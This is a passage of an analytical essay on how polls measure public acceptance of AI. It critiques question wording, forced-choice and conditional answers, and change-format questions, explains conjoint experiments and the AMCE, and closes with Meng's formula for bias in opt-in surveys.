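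The 5% figure is the hardest to defend. Many people would think that "normal business processes" describes the status quo better than "as quickly as possible" does, and Bryson Gillette itself counted both answers as acceptance of development "under current conditions", for a total of 17%. The firm's summary adds to the confusion by putting this group at just under one in ten.

The institute's survey summary reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute released the poll alongside a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (which the institute's website now dates to March 2026), leaves out "never" and describes the 64% as the share who want no superintelligence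 "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable".

The shorter version is an accurate count of the people who oppose building superhuman AI today, since those who would never build it also oppose building it before the proof. But it suggests that proof would satisfy all 64%, when only 34% said it would. The other 30% were offered the conditional answer and chose "never". This matters because the statement would lift the prohibition only after both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". If scientists reached that consensus and nobody changed their answer, 30% of Americans would still be opposed.

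Hardin also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100. That counts the 11% who favour normal business development and the 4% with no recorded view as opponents of a race. Fortune (2025) reported that the public "generally agreed with the statement", which is fair for the prohibition but much less certain for the conditions for lifting it.

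Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate several approaches one at a time, which gave different results from making them choose. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73% support, and an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe got 64%. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both. A pause and slow development can't happen at the same time, although some people may have wanted one after the other. People can approve of every cautious option when they rate each one separately, so a pollster has to make them choose to learn which one they prefer.

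Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how many of 16 questions about AI's present abilities they answered correctly. On superhuman AI, 20% of low scorers were "ambiguous" and 8% fell into none of the firm's groups, compared with 13% and 2% of high scorers. This could be satisficers choosing the middle of the list, as Krosnick's account predicts, or people who were unfamiliar with the subject. The groups differed more in opposition, with 72% of high scorers choosing "never" or "only after", against 49% of low scorers. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people choose the cautious answers. However, the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people, so people who follow the warnings about AI would have scored well on it.

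### What was the alternative?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) included arguments from both sides in its polls on SB 1047, but tried a different design in June 2026. It asked likely voters to choose between two policies at a time, or answer "not sure", and varied the pairs. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and results for 1,007 people from opt-in panels.

| Pair on offer | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
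|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Local data centers with AI guardrails, or with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Local data centers with AI guardrails, or none | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| No local data centers, or centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

A ban on more powerful AI was chosen by 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was guardrails. At least 42% of the sample therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" more than a demand for prohibition, and the numbers support this interpretation.

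The three pairs also allow a rough guess at the result if AIPI had put all three policies in one question. If the 8% who preferred no regulation to guardrails also preferred guardrails to a ban, which seems likely, then 58% would have put guardrails first, 21% the ban and 8% no regulation, with 13% unsure. Two other polls suggest that committed support for prohibition is about this size. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports that 17.7% of 1,000 adults picked "Ban the use of AI" from a long list of policies in June 2026, and 17% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted expert-level AI never developed. But the three prohibitions cover different things, so the similarity of the figures may be partly coincidence.

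AIPI's "ban" option was conditional. It would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, but would allow them once research had proved that they would be safe, which is very close to "not until proven safe". A summary on AIPI's website calls the option "an outright ban" in one place and "a temporary ban" in another. A reader who sees 66% to 21% against "an outright ban" would be unlikely to guess that the 21% had chosen a policy that would lift the ban once safety was proved.

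In a third question with nearly the same condition, 82% of the same respondents agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control over them. Support for an "until" policy was therefore 82%, 63% or 21%, depending on the question, among the same people in the same sitting. Part of the 82% may be acquiescence, and "smarter than humans" describes more advanced AI than "more powerful than today's" does. But at least 61% of the sample agreed with the statement and did not choose the conditional ban over guardrails.

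They were not necessarily inconsistent. Under AIPI's guardrails option, the most advanced models would need protections that stop people from using them to make bioweapons and keep the models under human control. Someone who wants AI under control before it gets more powerful could reasonably think this policy achieves that without the delay. Under the ban, the safety research still had to be done, but the guardrails option did not prompt respondents to consider whether developers know how to build such guardrails. Respondents told that the guardrails might fail could well have chosen differently.

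AIPI says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Other questions in the survey did include critics' arguments, but the guardrails options gave no argument against regulation and mentioned no cost. The "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users and none on producers, a position few opponents of new AI laws would choose to describe their view. Milder alternatives got about three times the 8% that no regulation got, but still lost by wide margins. Company-led safety standards got 24%, against 62% for government-led ones, and voluntary review got 22%, against 65% for required review.

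### The same ban at 57% and 38%

The data center questions show most clearly how much the alternative matters. Both used the same wording for the ban, under which "new data centers would not be allowed to be built in your community". The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific regulation, and by 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails.

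The detailed tables in AI Policy Institute (2026) list 1,007 respondents for each data center question, so everyone answered all of them, although AIPI says it used split samples for some other questions. The 19-point difference therefore cannot come from one group having been more hostile to data centers than another. It is also unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error on the difference, allowing for the weighting, is between 3 and 8 points, depending on how many people changed their answers in each direction.

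AIPI did not publish a cross-tabulation of the two answers, so the exact number who switched is unknown, but the totals set minimums. At least 19% of the sample chose the ban the first time but not the second. Only 21% chose unregulated centers over none, while 47% chose regulated centers over none, so at least 26% accepted regulated centers without having accepted unregulated ones. These people are the survey's closest match to conditional accepters in the sense of A(i, x, c), where x is a local data center and c is the rules on its AI, though some may only have been unsure about the unregulated centers.

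Asking the same people has a disadvantage, because each question can affect answers to the next. If AIPI asked the questions in the order it published them, respondents had already chosen between guardrails and no regulation, and then picked regulated data centers over unregulated ones by 73% to 6%, before they saw the final pair. Those who had just preferred data centers with guardrails may have felt some pressure to stand by that choice. They may also have found those data centers attractive by contrast with the unregulated version. If a random half of the sample had seen only the final pair, the ban figure in that half might have been above 38%. Without that experiment, nobody knows how much of the 19 points is due to the guardrails.

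The difference also doesn't show which rule produced it. The option only listed things the guardrails might cover, from safety, security and transparency to extreme risks and retraining for workers. Almost none of this would change what it is like to live next to a data center. Support in the Politico poll fell once a data center raised energy bills, which AIPI's guardrails don't address. Perhaps the option reassured some respondents about jobs, and others just took "guardrails" to mean that somebody was in charge.

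AIPI's publicity claimed much more support than these figures show. AIPI's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes "majority support once safety guardrails are attached" and says that majorities of both parties, 72% and 77%, would accept such a data center. Those majorities come from the pair in which both options allowed the data center to be built. People who wanted no data center had to choose the regulated version, the unregulated version or "not sure". When people could refuse, support was 47%, with Democrats split 44% to 44% and Republicans in favour by 54% to 29%.

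Opinion was also changing while AIPI was conducting its survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a nearby data center rose from 49% of adults in spring 2026, when 21% were in favour and 30% neutral, to 61% in June and July. Neither Annenberg survey stated any conditions. The summer figure is much closer to AIPI's 57% than to its 38%, so people asked about data centers in general may be picturing ones without many rules. However, "oppose" is weaker than "not allowed", so this is only weak evidence.

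### Slow down, stop, or stop until

Answers about the speed of AI development also depend on the options offered. The 64% in the AP-NORC poll who said "too fast" could include both people who want a little more care and people who want every laboratory shut. A CBS News poll published on September 18, 2026, separated these groups. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

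Quinnipiac's four-answer question, also from September 2026, produced a similar result, with only 30% choosing a stop. Yet when the Future of Life Institute's respondents rated an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe, 64% supported it. Quinnipiac's respondents had to give up slowing down in order to choose stopping, while the institute's respondents could support both, and at least 37% of them supported both of its cautious policies. The lower figure does not show that support for a pause halved in a year, since by every sign worry about AI has not fallen.

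Many polls leave out the intermediate answers. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. The shares add up to 100%, so everyone counted had chosen one of the two sides. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

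These forced-choice questions make people pick between two stated positions, and each usefully states what choosing a position would mean giving up. But they treat two things that many people want as opposites. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% of people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. At least three in ten must have said both. A forced choice puts nearly all of them on the careful side, where they can't be distinguished from people who don't care about innovation.

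### How much is an "only if" answer worth?

A sceptic could say that "not until proven safe" is an easy answer to give. Few people want to tell an interviewer that companies should go ahead and build something unsafe, so the answer would be popular for any product or structure. In consumer experiments published in 1989, Simonson found that a product gains customers when it becomes the middle option in a set, because a compromise is easy to justify. "Only after" may also have benefited from its position between "never" and "go ahead".

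People evidently read the options and reacted to them, rather than choosing the conditional answer by reflex. If they had chosen it by reflex, it should have been about equally popular for both kinds of AI in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Instead, it fell from 40% for expert-level AI to 34% for superhuman AI, while "never" rose from 17% to 30%. AIPI's respondents also turned down a conditional ban by three to one when guardrails were available. These surveys can't establish whether someone who chose "only after" would spend money or wait to have the condition met, because the question mentioned neither.

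The lack of a threshold seems to me a more serious problem than the ease of the answer. The surveys contain evidence on this lack, so we can state the problem more exactly.

Someone who answers "not until proven safe" sees more risk in building a system today than she would accept, but her answer doesn't show how much she would accept. One person may accept a risk of one in a thousand and expect a few years of testing to get there. Another may accept no risk at all, and because no test can bring the risk she sees down to zero, her "until" amounts to "never". Both give the same answer, but a legislature that set the limit at one in a thousand would satisfy only the first.

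Someone also has to declare that the proof is good enough. In Bryson Gillette's survey, one adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and distrust was most common among those who had answered "never" or "only after". If a person wants proof but would not believe anyone who announced it, their condition can never be met. The firm did not report distrust separately for the two answers, so it may be concentrated among those who said "never".

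A vague condition is still somewhat informative, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. About as many of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment" as supported slow, heavily regulated development. Drug regulation has thresholds and an agency that applies them. Most respondents probably couldn't say what those thresholds are, but they endorsed a known way of setting them, which is more definite than a wish for safety.

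The remaining complaint is that advocates choose which conditions a poll offers. AIPI campaigns for AI regulation and found that AI guardrails make data centers more acceptable. In the same month, Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, reported that voters were receptive to data centers that run on clean energy. Both findings may be true, but each sponsor tested the condition it already promoted. A condition that no sponsor cares about, such as a cap on noise, may matter more to the neighbours and never appear in a poll.

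Results from pollsters with less at stake offer a partial check on AIPI's findings. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated in August 2026. These majorities are smaller than the 82% and 77% who chose AIPI's guardrails over no regulation. The general preference for rules therefore doesn't depend on AIPI's answer options, but the size of the majority probably does.

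Even when the answer options are fair, people can disagree about which side the conditional answers support. AIPI asked whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Half of its respondents said yes, until Congress passes federal legislation, while 20% would let states set their own rules and 16% would not let them regulate at all. AIPI added the 50% to the 20% and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology industry group, had found that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. TechNet could equally add AIPI's 50% to the 16% and report that 66% want state rules to give way once Congress acts.

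## Which conditions do people name, and do those conditions change their minds?

Some researchers let people name their own conditions instead of choosing from a pollster's list. But a person can sincerely name a condition and still not change her mind once it is met.

### Conditions in people's own words

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) recruited 197 people through Prolific, aiming for a mix of ages and ethnic groups rather than a representative sample. One hundred read about five jobs that AI might take over, and the other 97 read about five AI tools for personal health.

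For each use, participants first said whether the technology should be developed and how confident they were in that answer. Those who said yes then gave their reason by completing a sentence such as "Lawyer AI should be developed because...". They gave the condition that would reverse their judgment by completing "Lawyer AI should not be developed if...". Those who said no completed "should not be developed because..." and "should be developed if...". Finally, all participants said whether they would use the technology and how confident they were in that answer.

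Mun and colleagues coded each yes as 1 and each no as −1. An average of M therefore means that a share of (1 + M)/2 said yes, which gives these percentages:

| Use of AI | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
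| Nutrition optimizer | 93% | 85% |
| Healthier food swaps | 90% | 79% |
| Summaries of health research | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, but the range from 38% to 93% is far too wide to be due to chance. A single question about "AI" would have averaged out these differences.

Mun and colleagues then had a language model sort the conditions into three types, and an answer could count under more than one. Functionality (how well the system works) came up in 53% of answers. One participant would turn against medical AI if it often failed to diagnose correctly. Usage (how people use and supervise the system) came up in 40%. An opponent of the benefits interviewer would accept it if it only screened applications and left the decisions to people. Societal impact came up in 36%.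 One participant would reject the AI lawyer if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work". In 7% of answers, no condition would change the person's mind.

The order of the last two types is doubtful. Mun and colleagues report societal impact in 45% of answers for the jobs and 37% for the health tools, and functionality in 43% and 53%. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall shares should be about 41% for societal impact and 48% for functionality, not 36% and 53%. An earlier version of the paper, *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), used a different language model to sort the answers and put societal impact second at 42%, ahead of usage at 32%. The model in the published version agreed least with human readers on societal impact. Functionality comes first in both versions.

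The 7% probably underestimates how many people hold fixed views. A half-finished sentence ending in "if" implies that some condition exists, and naming one is easier than rejecting the sentence. Some participants also set standards that are nearly impossible to meet. One who favoured the lifestyle coach would change sides if "it caused harm to even one person", which a product with millions of users could hardly avoid.

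The conditions people name also reveal more about how AI could lose support than about how it could win it. For every use except the AI teacher, people who mentioned functionality were mostly supporters who would turn against a system that worked badly. Opponents of the AI teacher more often wanted some benefit to society before they would accept it. In about 30% of explanations about the teacher, people appealed to a rule, such as the view that children need human contact, while in 91% of those about IT support, they weighed benefits against drawbacks. Making the AI teacher more accurate would do little to persuade someone who objects that it isn't human.

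### Who should make the decision?

Human oversight is the condition that lawmakers most often write into rules for AI. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) measured how much of it people want in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners. The table gives averages across all seven.

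| Who should decide? | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can step in | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The same people also rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. In 2023, 52% of these ratings were "rather not acceptable" or "not acceptable at all". But when asked who should decide, people gave AI some role in 73% of answers. The two shares add up to 125%, so in at least a quarter of cases the same person called a decision by AI unacceptable and still wanted AI involved. A poll that asked only about acceptability would have counted these people as opponents.

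In the 17 months between the two surveys, the share of people choosing either of the two answers that combine AI with a human fell from 72% to 67%, and the only answer that grew was "a human alone". About 40% chose it in 2023 for the most serious decisions, such as those on prisoners and medical therapy. Baumann and colleagues conclude that there was an "increased demand for human oversight", but their figures suggest that more people wanted AI to have no part in the decision. A regulator who required more human checks might satisfy few of these people. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, though two surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the change.

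As with "only after", some people may have chosen the two combined answers as a compromise, and nobody told them that a human check might make a loan slower or more expensive.

### What would make people more comfortable?

In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel and offered them a list of reassurances. *How do people feel about AI?* reports that 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. 65% said the same of procedures for appealing an AI's decision, and 61% of information on how AI systems had reached decisions about them. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* specifies that the appeal would be to a human.

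Two years earlier, in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 62% chose laws and 59% chose appeals to a human. The share choosing laws therefore rose more than the share choosing appeals.

Respondents could tick as many items as they liked, so they never had to give up one for another. The question also did not record how comfortable each person was to begin with or how comfortable they would become. In the same survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. At least 35% of the sample must have been uncomfortable and also chosen laws. Some of them might accept such decisions once a law was in place, while others would go from very to fairly uncomfortable and still say no.

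### Can people report what would change their minds?

The Swiss and British surveys rely on people knowing how they would react to a condition. Psychologists have long doubted that they do. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers gave reasons for their choice, but none mentioned the pair's position.

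Questions about changes of mind have a more specific fault. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) studied what they call the change format, in which a pollster asks whether some information makes people more or less likely to support a person or policy. They begin with a poll on Roy Moore, who ran for the US Senate in Alabama in 2017 and faced allegations of sexual misconduct with teenagers. More evangelical Christians said the allegations made them more likely to vote for Moore than said the allegations made them less likely to, and many commentators were appalled.

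A simpler explanation is that Moore's supporters used the question to say that they supported him. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution. People asked how their attitude changed often report the attitude itself. In experiments, they compared such reports with the difference in attitudes between people who were given the information and people who weren't. The reports exaggerated how much the information had changed people's attitudes and were often wrong about the direction. The later *Errata* correct two misstated numbers and two other errors but don't change this conclusion.

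Graham and Coppock propose a "counterfactual format" that replaces the question about change with two questions about levels. *Counterfactual format* gives the example of an announced pause in the use of a vaccine. Respondents first rate their confidence in vaccines from 1 to 5. They then give the rating they would have given if the pollster had contacted them before the announcement. The pollster subtracts the second rating from the first to estimate the change.

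The survey company SurveyMonkey compared the two formats after a new variant of COVID-19 appeared. *How to ask about attitude change* reports that 39% of people were "more concerned" in the change format and 17% in the counterfactual format. The shares who were less concerned were 16% and 8%. SurveyMonkey considers the smaller numbers more accurate. They may well be, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it, because a format could also miss real changes.

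The question about comfort with AI is in the change format. Suppose a woman rates her comfort with AI in hospitals at 5 out of 5, and a new law would leave it there. She may still say that laws would make her more comfortable, because she feels positive about both AI and laws. A man's rating would rise from 1 to 3 if the law passed, but he says that nothing would make him more comfortable, because he dislikes AI. The pollster wrongly counts the woman as persuadable and the man as unpersuadable. If each gave two ratings, one for today and one for a world with the law, she would show no change and he would show a gain of two points.

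The 72% for laws could therefore be too high or too low. Graham and Coppock studied information that people had already received, while a law on AI would come in the future, so their results apply only partly. The two-rating version separates an attitude from a change in it, but it would still depend on people predicting their own reactions correctly, and someone might wrongly believe that an appeals process would win her over.

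### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment doesn't require people to predict their own reactions. The researcher describes an AI system as a short list of features, such as its accuracy, its cost and whether people can appeal. A computer picks the level of each feature at random. Respondents see two such systems side by side, choose one, and repeat this with new pairs. The researcher works out which features mattered from these choices instead of asking respondents.

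The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in 2014. It is the average change in the probability that people choose a system when one feature changes from one level to another. Let Yᵢ(a, b) be 1 if person i chooses a system that has level a of the feature, and 0 if not. Here b stands for everything else in the pair, meaning the system's other features and all the features of its rival. The AMCE of changing from level a₀ to level a₁ is

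AMCE = E[Yᵢ(a₁, b) − Yᵢ(a₀, b)],

where E is the average over all people and over all the combinations b, each weighted by how often the experiment shows it. Nobody sees the same pair with both levels, but because the levels are random, the researcher can simply subtract one success rate from the other, as in a split-ballot experiment. If people choose 55% of the systems that allow appeals and 45% of those that don't, the AMCE of allowing appeals is 10 percentage points.

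In the notation A(i, x, c), a conjoint experiment holds the use x fixed and varies the conditions c at random. However, it records which of two systems a person prefers, while A records whether she accepts a system at all. Someone who wants no AI in the visa office still has to pick one of the two.

### What changed people's choices in Britain

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran such an experiment with 2,143 people from an opt-in panel in December 2019. Everyone compared five pairs of AI systems for processing work visas, then five pairs for processing residents' parking permits. For a random half of participants, the parking officials had little discretion over who got a permit, and for the other half they had a lot. The table gives the main AMCEs in percentage points.

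| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of decisions correct instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Personal data kept and shared | not tested | −7 | −8 |
| Private developer instead of government | −5 | not tested | not tested |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
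| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement had the smallest or nearly the smallest effects. Only the 4-point effect for visas is significant at the usual 5% level. Horvath and colleagues also report that people wanted to cap human involvement at 25% when parking officials had much discretion. This is plausible, since an official with wide discretion can play favourites, but the evidence is weak because the result is significant only at the 10% level.

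Horvath and colleagues had expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's bad features. They tested whether the effects of low accuracy, high cost and the other features varied with the level of human involvement. Of the 66 combinations they report, one was significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about three. In that one, for parking offices with little discretion, people minded a £100 fee less when humans made most of the decision. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects of a few points, but they show no sign that human involvement makes people more willing to accept a system that is inaccurate or has no appeals.

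For visas, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% was worth 8 points, and having humans make 75% of the decision was worth 4. On average, people valued that much human involvement roughly as much as 5 percentage points of accuracy. This estimate depends on the levels that Horvath and colleagues chose. Accuracy ranged widely, from one wrong decision in five to one in a hundred. If it had varied only between 97% and 99%, it might have mattered less than human involvement did.

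### Stated and measured conditions compared

Appeals mattered to people in both the survey and the experiment. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% wanted them, and in Horvath and colleagues' experiment, removing them lowered acceptance of a system by 9 to 12 points. Mun and colleagues' participants named functionality most often, and it also had a large effect in the experiment, where it was tested as accuracy.

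The survey and the experiment gave different results on explanations. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 62% thought that an explanation should always accompany an AI's decision, and only 8% thought accuracy more important than an explanation. In the experiment, accuracy mattered several times as much as information about the algorithm. This may be partly because the survey asked about explanations of decisions, such as why the council refused your permit, which are more useful than the technical description available on request in the experiment. But people in the survey gave up accuracy only in the abstract, whereas those in the experiment could see that one system made 20 times as many mistakes as the other.

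The largest gap concerns human oversight. In more than nine in ten answers to the Swiss survey, people wanted a human to check the decision, make it with advice or make it alone. In the British experiment, adding human involvement changed choices by 4 points at most. The studies differ in too many ways to show that people praise oversight without really caring about it.

Horvath and colleagues described human involvement as a percentage, with an administrator processing the application and the algorithm making 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. It is unclear what making 25% of a decision means. People who want a doctor to check every scan want the doctor to be able to overrule the machine, which a percentage doesn't guarantee. The right to appeal comes closer, and it had one of the larger effects in the experiment, although the researchers didn't tell participants whether a human would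 hear the appeal. The public may care more about whether a human can correct a mistake than about how much of the work humans do.

The decisions differed as well. A parking permit matters less than a prisoner's release, and British respondents would not need a British work visa themselves. The average also combines groups that responded differently. Horvath and colleagues had asked people whether they would rather deal with an official or use an app. Those who preferred an official chose 47% of the visa systems in which humans made none of the decision, and 54% of those in which humans made three quarters of it. Human involvement made no clear difference to the choices of people who preferred apps. The experiment took place three years before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show how people would choose today.

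A fair test would describe the oversight concretely, for example as an officer who reviews every decision and can reverse it. It would use high-stakes decisions, attach a cost or delay to the review, and let people reject both systems, so that choosing one would be evidence of acceptance. It would still measure only first reactions, which might change after discussion with other people.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

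A newer conjoint experiment tested conditions on the law rather than on a single system. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

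The AMCE of safety over innovation was 12 points, about four times the effect of either other feature. On average, people preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these weaker preferences varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Safety led in every country, though its lead in China was small enough to be due to chance.

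An effect of 12 points means that people chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. But in 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time, since 0.57 × (60.5 − 39.5) is about 12. That lead is clear but much smaller than the 81% to 14% in Quinnipiac's forced choice between safety and innovation.

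Several things could explain the difference. People in the experiment also had to weigh who would make the rules and where they would apply, and even an "innovation" proposal was a form of regulation. Some respondents were also careless. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and the first proposal on the screen won 56% of the time whatever it contained. But the results were only slightly stronger among attentive respondents, so carelessness isn't the main reason.

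Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that support for regulating AI is broad and doesn't depend on a particular design. Their experiment didn't include human oversight as a feature. Because it measured support for rules, it also can't show whether any of them would make people accept more AI.

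### Does a positive average mean a majority?

Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik showed in 2022 that a feature can have a positive AMCE when most people don't want it, even if everyone chooses consistently. The AMCE combines how many people prefer a feature with how much it matters to them compared with the other features, so a minority that cares intensely can outweigh a majority that hardly cares.

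An invented example with three people and six AI systems for reading hospital scans shows this. The systems cost £10, £50 or £100 per scan, and at each price one has a doctor's check and one doesn't. Ann and Ben always choose the cheaper system. If the costs are equal, they choose the one without the check because it is faster. Carla chooses the system with the check, and if both or neither have it, she chooses the cheaper one. Each person compares every possible pair of systems, making 15 choices. Across those pairs, systems with the check appear 15 times in total, as do systems without it.

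| Person | Share of systems with the check chosen | Share of systems without the check chosen | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 of 15 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | −20 points |
| Ben | 6 of 15 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | −20 points |
| Carla | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | +60 points |
| Average | 53% | 47% | +7 points |

The check has a positive average effect, yet if the hospital held a vote on adding it at no extra cost, voters would reject it by two to one. Abramson and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest and largest share of people who could prefer a feature, given its AMCE. When the AMCE is small, that range usually includes both a majority for the feature and a majority against it.

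Kirk Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE is worth knowing in its own right. They argue that voters in elections almost never choose between candidates who differ in only one respect, so a party wants to know how a feature would change its expected share of the vote when everything else varies too. The AMCE estimates this. On their view, counting intensity is a strength, because Carla's vote does depend on the check, while Ann's and Ben's votes nearly always depend on the cost.

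They disagree more about how people should use the number than about the mathematics. A health ministry choosing between complete systems, each with its own price and safeguards, is in the position that Bansak and colleagues describe, and should want the check. A legislature voting on an amendment that requires the check and changes nothing else needs to know what the majority prefers, and the AMCE can mislead it about that. Legislators will face the same difficulty on a larger scale when they have to combine many people's conditions into one law.

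For the British visa systems, the average gain from human involvement was only 4 points, so a majority could have been either for or against it. The seven-country experiment could show majority preference more directly, because some of its pairs differed only in whether the proposal favoured safety or innovation. With three features of two levels each, about one pair in seven should differ in this way, or about 18,000 of the 128,000 choices. The share of those choices that went to safety would show which of the two the majority prefers when nothing else changes.

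## What can be learned from people who chose to answer?

Participants in the British and seven-country conjoint experiments came from online panels, whose members had signed up to take surveys. Government consultations and open web surveys depend even more on people choosing to take part, since anyone who hears about one can answer and most people never hear about it. They can collect tens of thousands of answers, far more than most polls, but that doesn't necessarily bring the results close to what the public thinks.

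### Why more answers don't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly what determines how far off such a result will be. Let f be the share of the population that answers, σ the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and holding the opinion. Then

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

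where the error is the average among people who answered minus the average among everybody.

To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people who answer and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for people whose opinion is yes and 0 for those whose opinion is no. The average of G among people who answer is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, or ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing this by f gives the formula. It holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers match people's opinions.

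Suppose 30,000 of a country's 50 million adults answer an open survey about AI, opinion is evenly split, and the correlation between supporting AI and answering the survey is 0.005. The share who answered, f, is 0.0006, so √((1 − f)/f) is about 40.8. The standard deviation of opinion, σ, is 0.5. The error is therefore 0.005 × 40.8 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points, and the survey shows 60% support when the true figure is 50%. The usual formula for 30,000 people would give a margin of error of only 0.6 points. A random sample of 24 people would typically be off by about as much as this survey.

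Because so few people answer, a correlation of 0.005 corresponds to a large difference in behaviour. About 7.2 in every 10,000 supporters answered, against 4.8 in every 10,000 opponents, so supporters were 50% more likely to take part. One email from a campaign group could easily cause that difference. If supporters are always 50% more likely to answer, the survey will show about 60% support whether 300 or 3 million people answer. Meng writes, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because a larger sample shrinks the reported margin of error without correcting the bias.

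Random selection works because it keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N for a population of N people. For 50 million adults that is 0.00014, about 35 times smaller than in the example. Meng estimated from a large American election survey that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With ρ that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

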